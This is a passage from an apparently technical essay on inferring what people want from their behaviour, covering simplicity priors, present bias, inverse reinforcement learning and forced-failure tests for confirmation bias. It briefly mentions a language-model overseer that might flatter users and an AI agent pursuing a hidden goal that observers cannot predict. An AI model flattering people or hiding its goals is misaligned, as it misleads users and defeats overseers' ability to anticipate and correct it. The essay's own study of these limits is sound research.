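The critics reply that a program can contain more information without being longer. The shortest program for listing the first million decimals of the square root of two calculates the root. It is far shorter than the list, and it also shows where the digits come from, which the list doesn't. Similarly, if the shortest program for a person's behavior already computes it from their wants and weaknesses, including the map of mistakes adds almost nothing to its length.

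The dispute therefore turns on one quantity,

K(π, b) − K(π),

the number of bits that it takes to add the map once the overseer has the shortest program for the behavior. The critics think it could be close to zero, and Armstrong thinks it is large. The following bit counts are invented, and show what each view implies.

| Shortest program for | If the critics are right | If Armstrong is right |
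|---|---|---|
| The behavior alone | 1,000,010 | 1,000,000 |
| The sensible pair | 1,000,000 | 1,005,000 |
| The sensible pair with both signs flipped | 1,000,020 | 1,005,020 |
| The no-wants pair | 1,000,030 | 1,000,020 |

On the critics' numbers, the sensible pair is 30 bits shorter than the no-wants pair, so the razor favors it by about a billion to one. On Armstrong's numbers, it is 4,980 bits longer, and the odds against it are about 10^1,500 to one. Propositions 7 and 8 hold in both columns with c = 30, so we can't use them to tell which column is right. A small change to the language could also reverse the critics' ordering, because 30 bits is only about four characters of text.

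The submitted version of the paper treated the complexity of this map as a formal assumption. The reviewer who had asked about the constant called that assumption strong and unjustified. After reading Armstrong and Mindermann's response, the reviewer found the explanation convincing and raised the paper's score.

Armstrong's column seems more likely, mainly because a brain probably doesn't contain one reward function and one planner. If behavior comes from the tangle of processes Christiano described, the shortest program for it would describe habits, reflexes and competing drives. Someone would still have to decide whether each one is part of what the person wants or gets in the way of it. The pull of a warm bed, for example, could be either. Labeling 5,000 such components would take up to 5,000 bits, unless a simple rule sorted them all. Nobody has found such a rule or shown that none exists,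 so the conjecture remains open.

Favoring simplicity can still help an overseer find the components of a person's behavior. Suppose a person has thirty habits such as turning off alarms, breaking diets, missing deadlines and putting off saving. Describing each as a separate taste at 20 bits would take 600 bits, while a single rule that the person gives extra weight to whatever is immediate might take 50. An overseer that favors short programs would find the rule. But it could write the rule into the planner, as a weakness, or into the reward function, as a genuine liking for immediate comfort. The two programs would be about the same length, so favoring the shorter one wouldn't settle whether the pattern is a mistake.

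If the razor can't supply the labels, the overseer needs a further assumption, which might be short. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* suggests that an AI system which already understands human concepts might need only a one-sentence instruction to read a collection of psychology research and take it as roughly true. The research itself contains the thousands of judgments about bias. When a reader asked whether this would produce the right assumptions, Armstrong said it would not, but he expected it to come much closer than other approaches.

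### Scoring goals by how well the behavior serves them

Some alignment researchers have proposed a different use of simplicity. Instead of looking for the shortest pair, the overseer asks how well the person's behavior serves each possible goal, and subtracts the complexity of the goal:

score(R) = log₂(1/f) − K(R).

Here f is the fraction of policies in some reference group that serve R at least as well as the person does. If only one policy in a thousand does as well, the first term is about 10 bits. The method assumes that people are good at getting what they want and that what they want is fairly simple to describe. It doesn't require them to have an explicit goal in their heads.

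Suppose a person makes the healthy choice in 80 of 100 yes-or-no decisions that affect their fitness. Suppose also that the goal of being fit takes 20 bits to describe, and that the reference group is people who decide everything by tossing a coin. About one coin-tosser in 1.8 billion makes 80 or more healthy choices, which corresponds to about 31 bits. Subtracting the 20 bits needed to describe the goal gives it a score of about 11. The opposite goal scores about −20, because nearly every coin-tosser serves it at least as well as this person does. Having no wants scores about 0, because everyone serves an empty goal equally well. Under these assumptions, the method therefore rejects both the sign flip and the no-wants pair, which program length alone could not do.

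The goal of doing exactly what this person does is harder to reject. Coin tosses would match all 100 choices with probability 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, so this goal scores 100 bits minus the length of a program for the person's behavior. If the 20 lapses are scattered at random, that program needs about 69 bits to list them and 20 for the healthy pattern, which leaves the copying goal with a score of 11, the same as fitness.

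But the more regular a bias is, the more it looks like part of the goal. Suppose that all 20 lapses come before seven in the morning and that a 15-bit rule covers them. The program shrinks to 35 bits, and the copying goal scores 65. The overseer would conclude, by a margin of 54 bits, that the person wants to stay in bed until seven and be fit later in the day.

A designer could change the reference group so that simple policies count for more. The person's own policy, at 35 bits, then has a weight of about 2⁻³⁵, and the copying goal drops to about zero. The fitness goal also drops to about zero, because a program that pursues fitness without lapses needs only slightly more than 20 bits and outperforms the person. Limiting the computing time of policies in the group might break this tie by excluding planners that perform better than a human could. The designer would then be deciding how competent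 a person has to be before the overseer credits them with a goal, which is an assumption about the planner.

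## What can behavior settle when only a few models compete?

Theorem 1 leaves the overseer with billions of planners, but psychologists and economists have described far fewer kinds of irrationality. An overseer could assume that one of these descriptions fits the person and use the person's behavior to choose among them. This strong assumption about the planner changes the problem a great deal.

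For the person who signs up for the run and then stays in bed, we assume that signing up takes a little effort and has no value in itself, that getting up has a disutility of 8 units at six in the morning, and that the run brings a benefit b later. The overseer considers three planners.

- A consistent person gives the later benefit its full weight and signs up only for runs they will go on.
- A *naive* present-biased person counts anything later than now at 84% of its value, and doesn't foresee on Sunday that they will do the same on Monday.
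- A *sophisticated* present-biased person has the same bias but foresees it, so they don't sign up for a run they would skip.

Only the naive person signs up and then stays in bed. On Sunday the cost and the benefit are both in the future, so they sign up if b is more than 8. On Monday the cost is immediate, so they stay in bed if 0.84 × b is less than 8, which means b is less than about 9.5. An overseer who sees both choices can therefore infer that the person is naive and that the benefit is between 8 and about 9.5.

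This result depends largely on the assumptions. If signing up could have value in itself, the behavior would also fit a consistent person who wants to look good. And if the overseer didn't know the 84% figure, a benefit of 15 with a weight of 50% would fit the behavior just as well.

### Estimating present bias

Economists usually describe present bias with two numbers. The discount factor δ measures how much value a reward loses with each period of delay, and β is an extra penalty on everything that isn't immediate. A person at time 0 values a series of rewards u₀, u₁, u₂ and so on at

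u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …).

With β = 1 the person is consistent. (This β is unrelated to the noise parameter in the Boltzmann formula, which equals 1 throughout this section.)

Two choices are enough to calculate both numbers. Suppose someone is indifferent between $100 now and $125 in a month, and also between $100 in twelve months and $105 in thirteen. In the second choice both payments are delayed, so β cancels out:

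100 = 105δ, so δ ≈ 0.95.

In the first choice only the larger payment is delayed:

100 = 125βδ, so βδ = 0.8 and β = 0.84.

No consistent person could make both choices if money is worth the same to them every month, because the first requires a δ of 0.80 and the second a δ of 0.95.

The calculation assumes that $125 is worth 1.25 times as much to the person as $100. If value grows with the square root of the amount, the same answers give δ ≈ 0.98 and β ≈ 0.92, so half the apparent bias disappears. The estimate also depends on what counts as "now". Balakrishnan, Haushofer and Jakiela (2017), in *How Soon Is Now?*, estimated β for money at 0.90 to 0.92, but found present bias only when they made same-day payments immediately after the experiment.

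The calculation also assumes stable tastes. A person with no present bias might have rent due today, so that a dollar is worth 19% more to them now than it will be next month. Then 100 × 1.19 = 0.952 × 125, and both answers fit with β = 1. To test for this, the overseer could wait twelve months and then offer $100 on the spot or $105 a month later. Someone with β = 0.84 would take the $100, because the delayed $105 feels like $84, while someone who was only short of money for last year's rent would still be indifferent. But taking the $100 would not prove present bias, because the person may have another bill due.

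If tastes can change freely from day to day, the overseer can never tell how present-biased a person is from when they complete a task. *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices* (Heidhues and Strack, 2021) shows this with a simple construction for tasks with a deadline. Suppose the task takes either one unit of effort or none on any given day, and the chance that it takes none equals the observed chance that the person completes it that day. The model then fits perfectly for any value of β, the person's present-bias parameter.

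### What economists can recover from repeated choices

Dynamic discrete choice models apply this kind of reasoning to long sequences of decisions, such as when to replace a car. The person repeatedly picks from a short list of actions, and each choice affects the situations they face later. The unknowns are the reward function, the discount factor and the person's beliefs about what each action leads to. Economists usually assume these beliefs are correct.

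Under the standard assumption about the person's private reasons for varying their choices, known as shocks, the Boltzmann formula holds, and the observer can work backward from the choice probabilities:

log[π(a|s) / π(a′|s)] = Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′).

Someone who runs on 95% of mornings must value running about 2.94 (log 19) more than staying in bed, counting everything that follows from each choice. In each situation, the observer learns only this difference between the two actions but needs a reward for each, so one number per situation remains free. These free numbers are the bonuses Φ described in the first section, and adding them to a reward function is called *potential shaping*.

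The following two reward functions differ only by potential shaping. Both describe someone who signs up for the run and usually goes. For simplicity, they leave out discounting between Sunday and Monday.

| | Sign up | Run | Stay in bed after signing up | Free Monday without signing up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes running | −0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Likes signing up | 1.5 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

In both rows, signing up and running is worth 1.5, signing up and staying in bed is worth 0.5, and not signing up is worth 1, so the choice probabilities are identical. If the club then holds a lottery in which only one sign-up in ten wins a place and everyone else gets a free Monday, signing up is worth −0.5 + 0.2 + 0.9 = 0.6 to the person who likes running, so they would usually not sign up. It is worth 1.5 + 0 + 0.9 = 2.4 to the person who likes signing up, so they would be more likely to sign up than before.

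Economists often remove the ambiguity by assuming they know the reward for one action in every situation, for example that staying in bed is always worth 1. Rawat and Rust call this assumption "far from innocuous", because if it is wrong, the model still fits the observed choices perfectly but may mispredict choices when conditions change. They also cite research showing that some predictions about new conditions are the same for every reward function that fits, so the observer doesn't always need to choose among them.

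Identifying the discount factor, which measures how much the person cares about the future, is a separate problem that Rust described in 1994 and Magnac and Thesmar in 2002. Under the trivial reward, the logarithm of each action's probability, every situation has a value of zero, so the future adds nothing to the comparison between actions. That reward therefore fits the behavior equally well whatever the discount factor is.

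Economists estimate the discount factor, δ, using *exclusion restrictions*, which are assumptions that some change affects a person's future rewards but not their current ones. Suppose the club announces that everyone who runs today gets a free massage tomorrow. This presumably doesn't change how it feels to get up, so someone who cared only about today would not respond. If the massage is worth 1 unit and the person's odds of running rise from 1:1 to 2.6:1, then δ is about 0.95, because log 2.6 ≈ 0.95.

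Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show that one such restriction narrows the discount factor δ to a finite set of values, which may contain more than one. Suppose that running today earns a massage worth 1 tomorrow but also commits the person to a committee meeting worth −1 the day after. This changes the log odds of running by δ − δ². If the observer measures a change of 0.16, δ could be 0.8, meaning the person cares about both days, or 0.2, meaning they hardly care about either.

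Present bias adds another unknown, β, so the observer needs another restriction. If a massage tomorrow has an effect of βδ = 0.80 and a massage the day after has an effect of βδ² = 0.76, then δ = 0.95 and β = 0.84. If the observer instead measures 0.83 and 0.73, the estimates become δ = 0.88 and β = 0.94, and most of the estimated bias disappears. In *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025) find that exclusion restrictions usually identify both numbers for a sophisticated person, but that precise estimates are hard to get. They explain that these restrictions don't capture well the distinctive feature of present bias, that people reverse their own plans.

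A known end date can also help. Tsubota (2021) proves in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* that β, δ and the reward function can be identified together from how a sophisticated person's choices change over a finite period.

### Why deadlines can mislead

Most of these models assume that the observer knows the shape of the distribution of the private shocks. Heidhues and Strack show that this assumption can determine the whole result. They consider someone who has to complete a task by a deadline, such as paying a parking fine, when the effort involved varies from day to day. A person who leaves it late could be present-biased, or could be sensibly waiting for an easier day.

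A two-day example shows why these are hard to tell apart. The task costs 4 or 10 units each day with equal probability, and the person must do it today or tomorrow. A consistent person expects a cost of 7 tomorrow, so they act today if the cost is 4 and wait if it is 10. Someone with β = 0.8 counts tomorrow's 7 as 5.6 and makes the same choices.

Heidhues and Strack prove a general version. If the chance of completing the task, for someone who hasn't yet done so, never falls as the deadline approaches, then for any β and any δ below 1, some distribution of costs that stays the same every day produces exactly that pattern. This is true for both naive and sophisticated people, so the timing alone contains no information about β. The problem can remain in practice even when the observer knows the general shape of the distribution. In their parking-fine example, a consistent person and one with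 β = 0.8 each have just over a 73% chance of paying on the last day if they haven't already paid, and their chances differ by less than 0.5% on every day of the month.

Assuming the wrong shape for the payoff distribution can also make a consistent person look biased. Heidhues and Strack simulate a consistent person with five days to finish a task. Their analyst knows the exact chance of completion each day, the true δ, and the mean and spread of the payoffs, but assumes the wrong distribution shape. Four standard shapes give estimates of β between 0.56 and 0.82, when the true value is 1. The best of them fits so closely that an analyst with a real dataset would not notice the error. In a variation with a naive person whose true β is 0.9, adding more days eventually moves the estimates further from the true value.

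The analyst can better distinguish present bias from waiting for an easier day by also learning, each day, how much the person would pay to keep the task open. The two affect this amount differently because the value of waiting falls quickly as the remaining days run out. In the same example, five days of this data provide almost no information about β, but twenty days are enough to estimate it closely if δ is known.

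### When the bias is known but the goal isn't

Even an overseer that knows the planner exactly may not be able to infer what the person would do without the bias. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies people who discount hyperbolically, so that a reward t steps away counts for 1/(1 + t) of its value. In its example, buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefit afterward has a reward of 30. Before buying, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home is worth 0. A naive person therefore buys the membership and goes home. A sophisticated person never buys it, and a *resolute* one, who sticks to the original plan, buys it and exercises.

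Suppose the overseer knows the person is naive and knows exactly how they discount. The first row of the table below gives the rewards from the example, and the second gives quite different rewards that lead to the same behavior.

| Buy | Exercise | Afterward | Value of exercising, judged at the gym | Total for buying and exercising, undiscounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −16 | 30 | −16 + 15 = −1 | 13 |
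| 1 | 4 | −10 | 4 − 5 = −1 | −5 |

In both rows the naive person values buying the membership at 1 before they start, and values exercising at −1 once they are at the gym. The two rows therefore give the same choice probabilities, even if the person chooses with some random error. But an overseer that corrects for the bias by removing the discounting would conclude that the person in the first row should exercise, while the person in the second row enjoys having the membership and would be worse off using it.

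Skalse and Abate prove that this happens in nearly every environment that ends after a limited number of steps. For any reward function, another one produces the same behavior but a different best policy under ordinary exponential discounting, unless the exponential discounting discounts the next step by the same amount as the person already does. This is because potential shaping adds rewards that cancel out at the person's own discount rates, but correcting the bias changes those rates, so the added rewards no longer cancel.

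This result concerns behavior in a single environment, so observing the person in other environments might rule out some of the alternatives. An overseer could also reject the second row because exercise is usually tiring at the time and good for people later. That assumption is plausible, but it is about what people want, which the overseer hoped to learn from the behavior.

### Inferring biases from actions

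Evans and colleagues, whose model of donuts and a vegetarian café appeared earlier, made an early attempt to infer goals and biases together. They describe each simulated person by what the person likes, what they believe about which places are open, how strongly they discount the future, how randomly they act, and whether they are consistent, naive or sophisticated. The model starts with equal probabilities over a limited range for each of these characteristics, then updates those probabilities based on the person's walk to lunch.

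One walker, Alice, takes the shortest route toward the café but turns off into a donut shop on the way. Another branch of the same shop was slightly closer to where she started, so neither a consistent donut lover nor a consistent café lover would have taken this route. If Alice knows where everything is, the model implies that she either acts very randomly or is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the donuts, but not by enough to resist them. The same reasoning confined the benefit of the run to between 8 and 9.5.

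The conclusion weakens when the model allows for mistaken beliefs, because Alice may not have known that the nearer branch was open. Evans and colleagues asked 31 people to explain her walk without telling them what she knew. The participants' explanations and the model's inferences both favored a false belief, or a simple preference for the second shop, over temptation. In another experiment, 120 people learned that the walkers had accurate knowledge and saw two trips that suggested a liking for the café. Those who then saw a walk like Alice's rated temptation highest.

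When a walker visited the donut shop twice and the café once, 54% of 50 participants thought the walker preferred the café, close to the model's 0.59. But the margin of error was seven points, so the participants may have been evenly split. Agreement with human judges also shows only that the model's inferences resemble people's. The walkers were drawings on a grid and had no actual preferences to check, and Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human judgment.

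In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) study a different bias, a tendency to overlook things. Their simulated driver plans using only some of the objects on the road. Attending to an object takes one unit of effort, so the driver tends to leave out whatever doesn't matter for the route, but may also have a habit of noticing or ignoring ice, traffic cones or parked cars. The researchers simulated 1,000 drivers with random habits, observed each on 125 short drives, and tried to recover the habits from the driving. This worked fairly well for ice and cones but less well for parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that drivers tend to notice parked cars whatever their habit, so the habit has little effect on their driving. With 215 simulated drivers in ten scenes from real traffic recordings, about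 twelve minutes of driving per driver was enough to recover three other habits.

Banerjee and colleagues also tested whether an observer who assumed full attention could explain the driving by adding rewards. One driver tended to ignore ice and drove over two icy patches between cones about equally often. The researchers gave standard IRL the true rewards and let it fit the randomness, the discount factor, and two added bonuses, one for driving on ice and one for ice between cones. The best-fitting model drove over the first patch, mostly avoided the second, and sometimes failed to reach the destination. This doesn't contradict Theorem 1, because the researchers allowed only two extra reward terms. The example shows that behavior can count against a planner when the overseer also restricts the rewards. The study used no human data, and it treated the driver's goal as known rather than inferring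 the goal and the bias together.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) infers both a reward function and how far ahead people plan from real human behavior. In one computer task, 52 participants crossed a road on foot, and in another, 47 overtook cars on a highway. Standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes that people plan all the way to the end of a task. The new method learns one reward function and several planners, which look 2 to 10 steps ahead for the pedestrians and 2.4 to 4.8 seconds ahead for the drivers, and estimates how much weight to give each planner in each situation. On held-out episodes, it predicted 64.7% of the pedestrians' actions and 71.8% of the drivers' actions, compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for standard IRL. When the mixture of planners had to stay fixed within each episode,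 accuracy fell to 61.7% and 67.5%, which suggests that letting foresight vary with the situation helps.

Better prediction is weak evidence about goals, though. A program that imitated the participants, with no reward function, predicted even better, at 68.9% and 79.4%. The new planners also changed the inferred goal only a little. The rewards from the two methods had a correlation of about 0.75 for the pedestrians and 0.86 for the drivers, close to the correlation between repeated runs of the same method. The method also assumes there is no potential shaping, setting every Φ to zero.

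Kim and colleagues looked for outside evidence by comparing the inferred foresight with questionnaire answers. Pedestrians whose foresight varied less between situations reported more anxiety, but the correlation was modest (−0.30) and no longer statistically significant after controlling for performance. Drivers whose foresight changed more near another car reported more impulsivity, with a correlation of 0.42 after the same adjustment, but that measure of foresight was poorly reproducible between training runs. The researchers describe the inferred foresight as a proxy, which they could test by putting participants under time pressure.

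An overseer that doesn't trust any list of biases could instead assume a limit on how badly people do. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) keeps every reward function under which each person falls short of the best policy by no more than a stated amount. If the people share a goal, adding more of them can narrow this set but never widen it. But someone has to state the amounts, and an amount that is too small excludes the true reward function. If a person lies in when a run is worth one unit more to them, an overseer that assumes they never lose more than half a unit per morning will rule out their true reward function. A reward function that values everything equally also always stays in the set, because every policy is equally good under it.

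### Is a measured bias a mistake?

Suppose the overseer knows for certain that the person who stays in bed has β = 0.84 and that the run brings a benefit of 9. At six on Monday morning, getting up is worth −8 + 0.84 × 9 = −0.44 to them. Without β, it would be worth −8 + 9 = 1. A friend who gets them out of bed therefore makes them better off by 1 if β is a mistake, but worse off by 0.44 if β reflects how much they care about comfort now.

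An overseer that calls β a mistake and one that calls it a preference use the same equation, so they predict the same action in every situation, including any experiment either could devise. Observing more behavior would improve both overseers' estimates of β but would not help them agree on whether it is a mistake or a preference.

The two overseers also disagree only when the bias changes what the person does. If the benefit were above 9.5, the person would get up, and both overseers would approve. If it were below 8, the person wouldn't sign up, and both would leave them alone. The person makes a plan and abandons it only when the benefit is between 8 and 9.5, and in that range the Sunday view and the Monday view recommend different things. Skalse and Abate point out that once preferences change over time, it is no longer clear what makes one policy better than another. Economists often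 adopt the Sunday view and treat β as an error, but they assume this rather than infer it from the data.

The same question comes up with attention and foresight. In the driving model, noticing an object takes a unit of effort. If that effort is a real burden, a driver who ignores a distant parked car has chosen sensibly and needs no help. A habit of ignoring ice looks more like a mistake, and almost any driver who skidded because of it would agree. But an overseer that relies on this agreement is using the driver's opinion as well as the driver's behavior.

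## Do experiments on the person reveal more than watching?

An overseer can't get around Theorem 1 by experimenting on the person, because the policy in that theorem already includes the person's response to every possible experiment. But a real overseer has seen only a small part of the policy. If it also has a short list of candidate models, it can look for a situation in which the models predict different actions and put the person in that situation. Offering runners a free massage, the exclusion restriction in the previous section, would be such an experiment.

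### When watching reveals nothing

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which watching someone cannot show whether they are biased, however long it continues. The person is modeled as a gambler choosing among slot machines, a setting known as a *multi-armed bandit*. Each machine pays out at its own fixed rate, which the gambler can learn only by playing. For example, one machine could stand for running in the morning and another for running in the evening. A payout would then be a run that the person truly enjoys, so the payout rates represent the person's preferences. The overseer sees which machine the person plays, but not the payouts or what the person makes of them. The researchers withhold the person's feedback partly because a language model that received it might flatter the person.

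The simulated gambler follows a rule called *Thompson sampling*. For each machine, the gambler has a range of plausible payout rates. Before every play, they draw one rate at random from each range and choose the machine with the highest draw. A machine they have rarely played has a wide range, so it sometimes gets the highest draw and is played again. The ranges narrow with experience, and an unbiased gambler settles on the best machine.

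Now suppose this person's experience is distorted, so that the person recognizes 90% of successes but mistakes 30% of failures for successes.

| | True rate | Rate the person experiences |
|---|---|---|
| Evening run | 0.5 | 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.60 |
| Morning run | 0.2 | 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.42 |

According to Theorem 4.3 of the paper, this person acts exactly like an unbiased person whose true rates are 0.60 and 0.42. Both start with the same beliefs, so the two are equally likely to make any given first choice. After that choice, they are equally likely to record a success, and the same record leads them to the same new beliefs. This repeats in every later round, so an overseer that considers both people possible learns nothing about which one it is watching.

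This distortion does little harm, because the person still comes to prefer the evening. Biechy and colleagues also simulate a distortion in which 30% of successes and 80% of failures register as successes. With the same true rates, the person would perceive success rates of 0.55 for the evening and 0.70 for the morning, and would settle on mornings. An overseer that trusted their choices would then help them get up for morning runs, which they rarely enjoy.

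In simulations with 10,000 records of each type of person, standard classifiers and the best possible decision rule all identified the biased person 50% of the time, as the theorem requires. An observer who also saw the payouts could tell the two types apart. The overseer therefore doesn't need the experiment if it can learn the true rates another way, but when the rates represent a person's preferences, they are what the overseer is trying to learn.

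### The forced-failure test

Confirmation bias differs from this fixed distortion because it depends on what the person already believes. In the paper's model, successes always register, but a person who expects a machine to pay out with probability m notices a failure with probability at most

C(1 − m)^p,

where C and p set the strength of the bias and p is greater than 1. With C = 1 and p = 2, someone who expects a machine to pay out 90% of the time notices at most 1% of its failures.

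Such a person can get stuck on a worse option. The researchers simulated four machines with payout rates of 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and a gambler who started out optimistic about the first. In 1,824 of 4,000 runs, the gambler got stuck on that machine. After 1,000 rounds, the shortfall from always playing the best machine was 17 times as large for biased gamblers as for unbiased ones. Something similar may happen when people judge pain. *Social information creates self-fulfilling prophecies in judgments of pain* (2026) explains that a misleading cue about how much something will hurt should lose its influence with experience, but may not if the expectation changes how the pain feels and people also learn less from whatever contradicts the cue.

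To expose confirmation bias, the overseer makes the person's favorite machine fail many times in a row. In the paper's main simulation, the person begins as if they had seen five successes and one failure on that machine, so they expect it to pay out 83% of the time, compared with 33% and 38% for the other two. After 16 forced failures, an unbiased person's tally is 5 successes and 17 failures, and their expectation falls to 23%. A strongly biased person counts the failures as successes, so their tally is 21 successes and 1 failure, and their expectation rises to 95%. The overseer then lets the person choose freely, and someone who still plays the favorite is probably biased.

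This one choice identified the person's type correctly 95% of the time after 16 rounds, although the proof guarantees that accuracy only after 260. In a gentler version, the overseer never forces anyone to play the favorite and makes it fail only when they choose it. This version took 27 rounds but imposed fewer failures on unbiased people, 9.6 on average rather than 16.1, because they soon moved to another machine.

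The test works only if the overseer knows how confident the person already is, the person accepts every rigged result as genuine, and the bias is extreme. The main simulation used C = 0.01, so the biased person initially notices about one failure in 3,600. With C = 4, the person still misses 89% of failures at the start, but the gentler version could no longer reach 95% accuracy within 600 rounds.

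Real people seem to be less extreme. *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* (Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2017) found that participants in learning tasks gave more weight to results that confirmed their choices than to those that contradicted them. But giving a failure less weight is different from counting it as a success. Suppose someone closes only 10% of the gap between expectation and result after each failure. Sixteen failures would still reduce their expectation from 83% to 15%, so they would leave the machine and the test would classify them as unbiased.

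The test can also err in the other direction, because someone may keep playing the same machine out of habit. *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning* (Sugawara and Katahira, 2021) addresses this problem in laboratory data, where biased learning and a plain tendency to repeat choices both make people stick with an option. An overseer who considers only "unbiased" and "confirmation bias" as possible models would mistake the habit for confirmation bias.

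### What forced failures can miss

Forced failures may not reveal a fixed distortion. For example, someone who overlooks 30% of successes but always notices failures would register a forced failure just as an unbiased person would, so an overseer couldn't use it to tell them apart. Biechy and colleagues prove this for any schedule of forced failures. They don't test forced successes, which should work better here because the biased person would miss some of them.

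The person who mistakes 30% of failures for successes is easier to detect. After 16 rigged failures, they would have counted about five as successes and expect the machine to pay out 45% of the time, while an unbiased person would expect 23%. The two would then behave differently, but the paper doesn't give the length of test needed. It also leaves open whether watching alone could reveal confirmation bias, because its impossibility proof covers only fixed distortions.

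Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, also served as the overseer. From choices alone, its accuracy was between 49% and 51%. With a record of the forced failures as well, its yes-or-no verdicts were right at most 68% of the time. Its confidence scores were more useful. With 50 rounds of forced play, they ranked a randomly chosen biased person above a randomly chosen unbiased one about 92% of the time. The model could partly detect the bias, but it used a poor threshold for calling someone biased.

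In a separate experiment, the same model played the user. When a machine's track record suggested it would pay out 83% of the time, the model reported 35% of failures as successes but never reported a success as a failure. This resembles confirmation bias, but the 35% rate is far below the 89% at which the gentler test had already failed.

### Choosing the environment, or watching someone learn

Experiments can recover much more if the overseer assumes that the person chooses optimally. Amin and Singh's method first finds the best and worst outcomes by letting the person choose between pairs. The person then chooses between getting each remaining outcome for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst. If the person prefers an evening run to a 50% chance of the best outcome, the run is worth more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the next gamble offers 75%. Seven such choices locate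 the value to within 0.01, and one experiment can test every outcome at once.

The answers are reliable only if the assumption holds. Someone who avoids gambles might choose the run over a 90% chance of the best outcome, and the overseer would then value the run above 0.9. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which also lets the overseer choose the environments, relies on a similar assumption that behavior is approximately optimal.

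Watching can be more informative while the person is still learning. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) explain in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* that someone still trying out the options may show how much worse the others are than the best one, while someone who already knows what they like shows only that the others are worse. With common learning rules, the number of times a person tries an option before giving up on it grows with the inverse square of the gap between it and the best one, so an option half as far behind gets about four times as many tries.

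But the overseer needs to know the rule the person follows. A person might try everything at random for a month and then stick with their favorite, in which case their choices show which option they prefer but not by how much. Guo and colleagues also prove that the error in estimating an option's value can't, in general, shrink faster than one over the square root of the number of times the person tries it. The overseer therefore learns least about the options the person abandons first.

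*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* showed that an overseer that assumes only that the person eventually learns to choose well can generally identify just their favorite option. For example, someone who runs in the evening from the first day may hate mornings or may like both equally. Under the Boltzmann rule, the overseer can also estimate how much the person values the other options, but it may misjudge what the person currently believes, and the person may still be wrong about what they like. The paper leaves open what an overseer could gain by acting as well as observing.

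*Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026) aims to recover only what the person currently believes. For a family of rules similar to Thompson sampling, the probability of each choice depends on the person's estimates and on how uncertain the person is about them. The overseer can calculate that uncertainty from what the person knew at the start and how often they have tried each option, then infer the estimates from the choice probabilities.

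This works best while the person is undecided. In one version of the rule, with two equally uncertain options, a change from 98% to 99% in how often the person picks the favorite changes the estimated gap about ten times as much as a change from 60% to 61%. When the person almost always picks the favorite, a slight error in measuring how often can therefore make the estimate badly wrong. The method also recovers the person's beliefs even when they are false. For the person who experiences 0.60 and 0.42, it would find a gap of 0.18, although the true gap is 0.30.

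### Predicting choices in a new setting

Past behavior may not predict what an agent will do in new conditions, even if the observer knows its goal. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves this for AI systems, using the example of a system that chooses between two treatments. Its goal is for patients to recover, and it knows exactly how well each treatment works in its current hospital. It then has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure. Two models of how the treatments work fit all the existing data equally well.

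| | Recover with treatment A | Recover with treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Current patients | 60% | 40% |
| With the second drug, first model | 80% | 20% |
| With the second drug, second model | 40% | 80% |

Only 40% of current patients already have the blood pressure that the drug produces. Nobody has seen how the others would respond to treatment if their blood pressure changed, so the two models can disagree about them. An observer who doesn't know which model the system has learned can't predict its choice. A trial in which the system treats a few patients on the second drug would settle the question.

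Bellot and colleagues calculate when existing data can rule out a choice an agent might make under new conditions. This is easier if those conditions were already common in the old data, or if the observer has seen the agent in several environments. If conditions change in a completely unknown way, the observer can't rule out anything. The same is true if the agent pursues a hidden goal and the observer doesn't know how that goal relates to the measured one. An overseer trying to learn what a person wants is in roughly this position.

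### Tricking people in order to understand them

The forced-failure test would be unpleasant for the person. To find out whether someone is biased about evening runs, the overseer would have to spoil 16 in a row without admitting it. Biechy and colleagues call this far too disruptive for real use. They want fabricated outcomes strictly banned and tests run only with consent and when little is at stake.

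Deception can also spoil the measurement. A person who suspects that someone has rigged the machine has good reason to ignore its failures, and the overseer would then mistake this correct suspicion for a bias. Others may leave the machine out of annoyance, whatever they believe about it.

Most of the burden could fall on unbiased people. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people are biased and the gentler test misclassifies 5% of each group. It would flag 95 biased people and 45 unbiased ones, after imposing about 8,600 failures on the 900 unbiased people. The overseer would still have to work out how to help the people it flagged.

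Many experiments don't need deception. *Rapid, precise, and reliable measurement of delay discounting* describes a method that uses a person's previous answers to choose each new question about rewards now or later, so that every answer is as informative as possible. The method needs a model of how people weigh delays, so the restricted list comes first here too. An overseer can also present true evidence, as the gym researchers did when they showed members their past attendance. If a person dismisses accurate records they can check, that is some evidence of confirmation bias.

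## Is it enough to assume that people are nearly rational?

An experiment can separate two planners only after the overseer has narrowed the candidates to a few. Most methods do this by assuming that people do roughly what is best by their own goals and that any departure from that is error. The Boltzmann formula is the usual version of this assumption, including in much of the training of language models on human feedback. The assumption is a sensible starting point, since most people who walk to a café want to get there. But "roughly" can be defined in several ways, which don't all prevent the same mistakes by the overseer.

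### What near-rationality rules out

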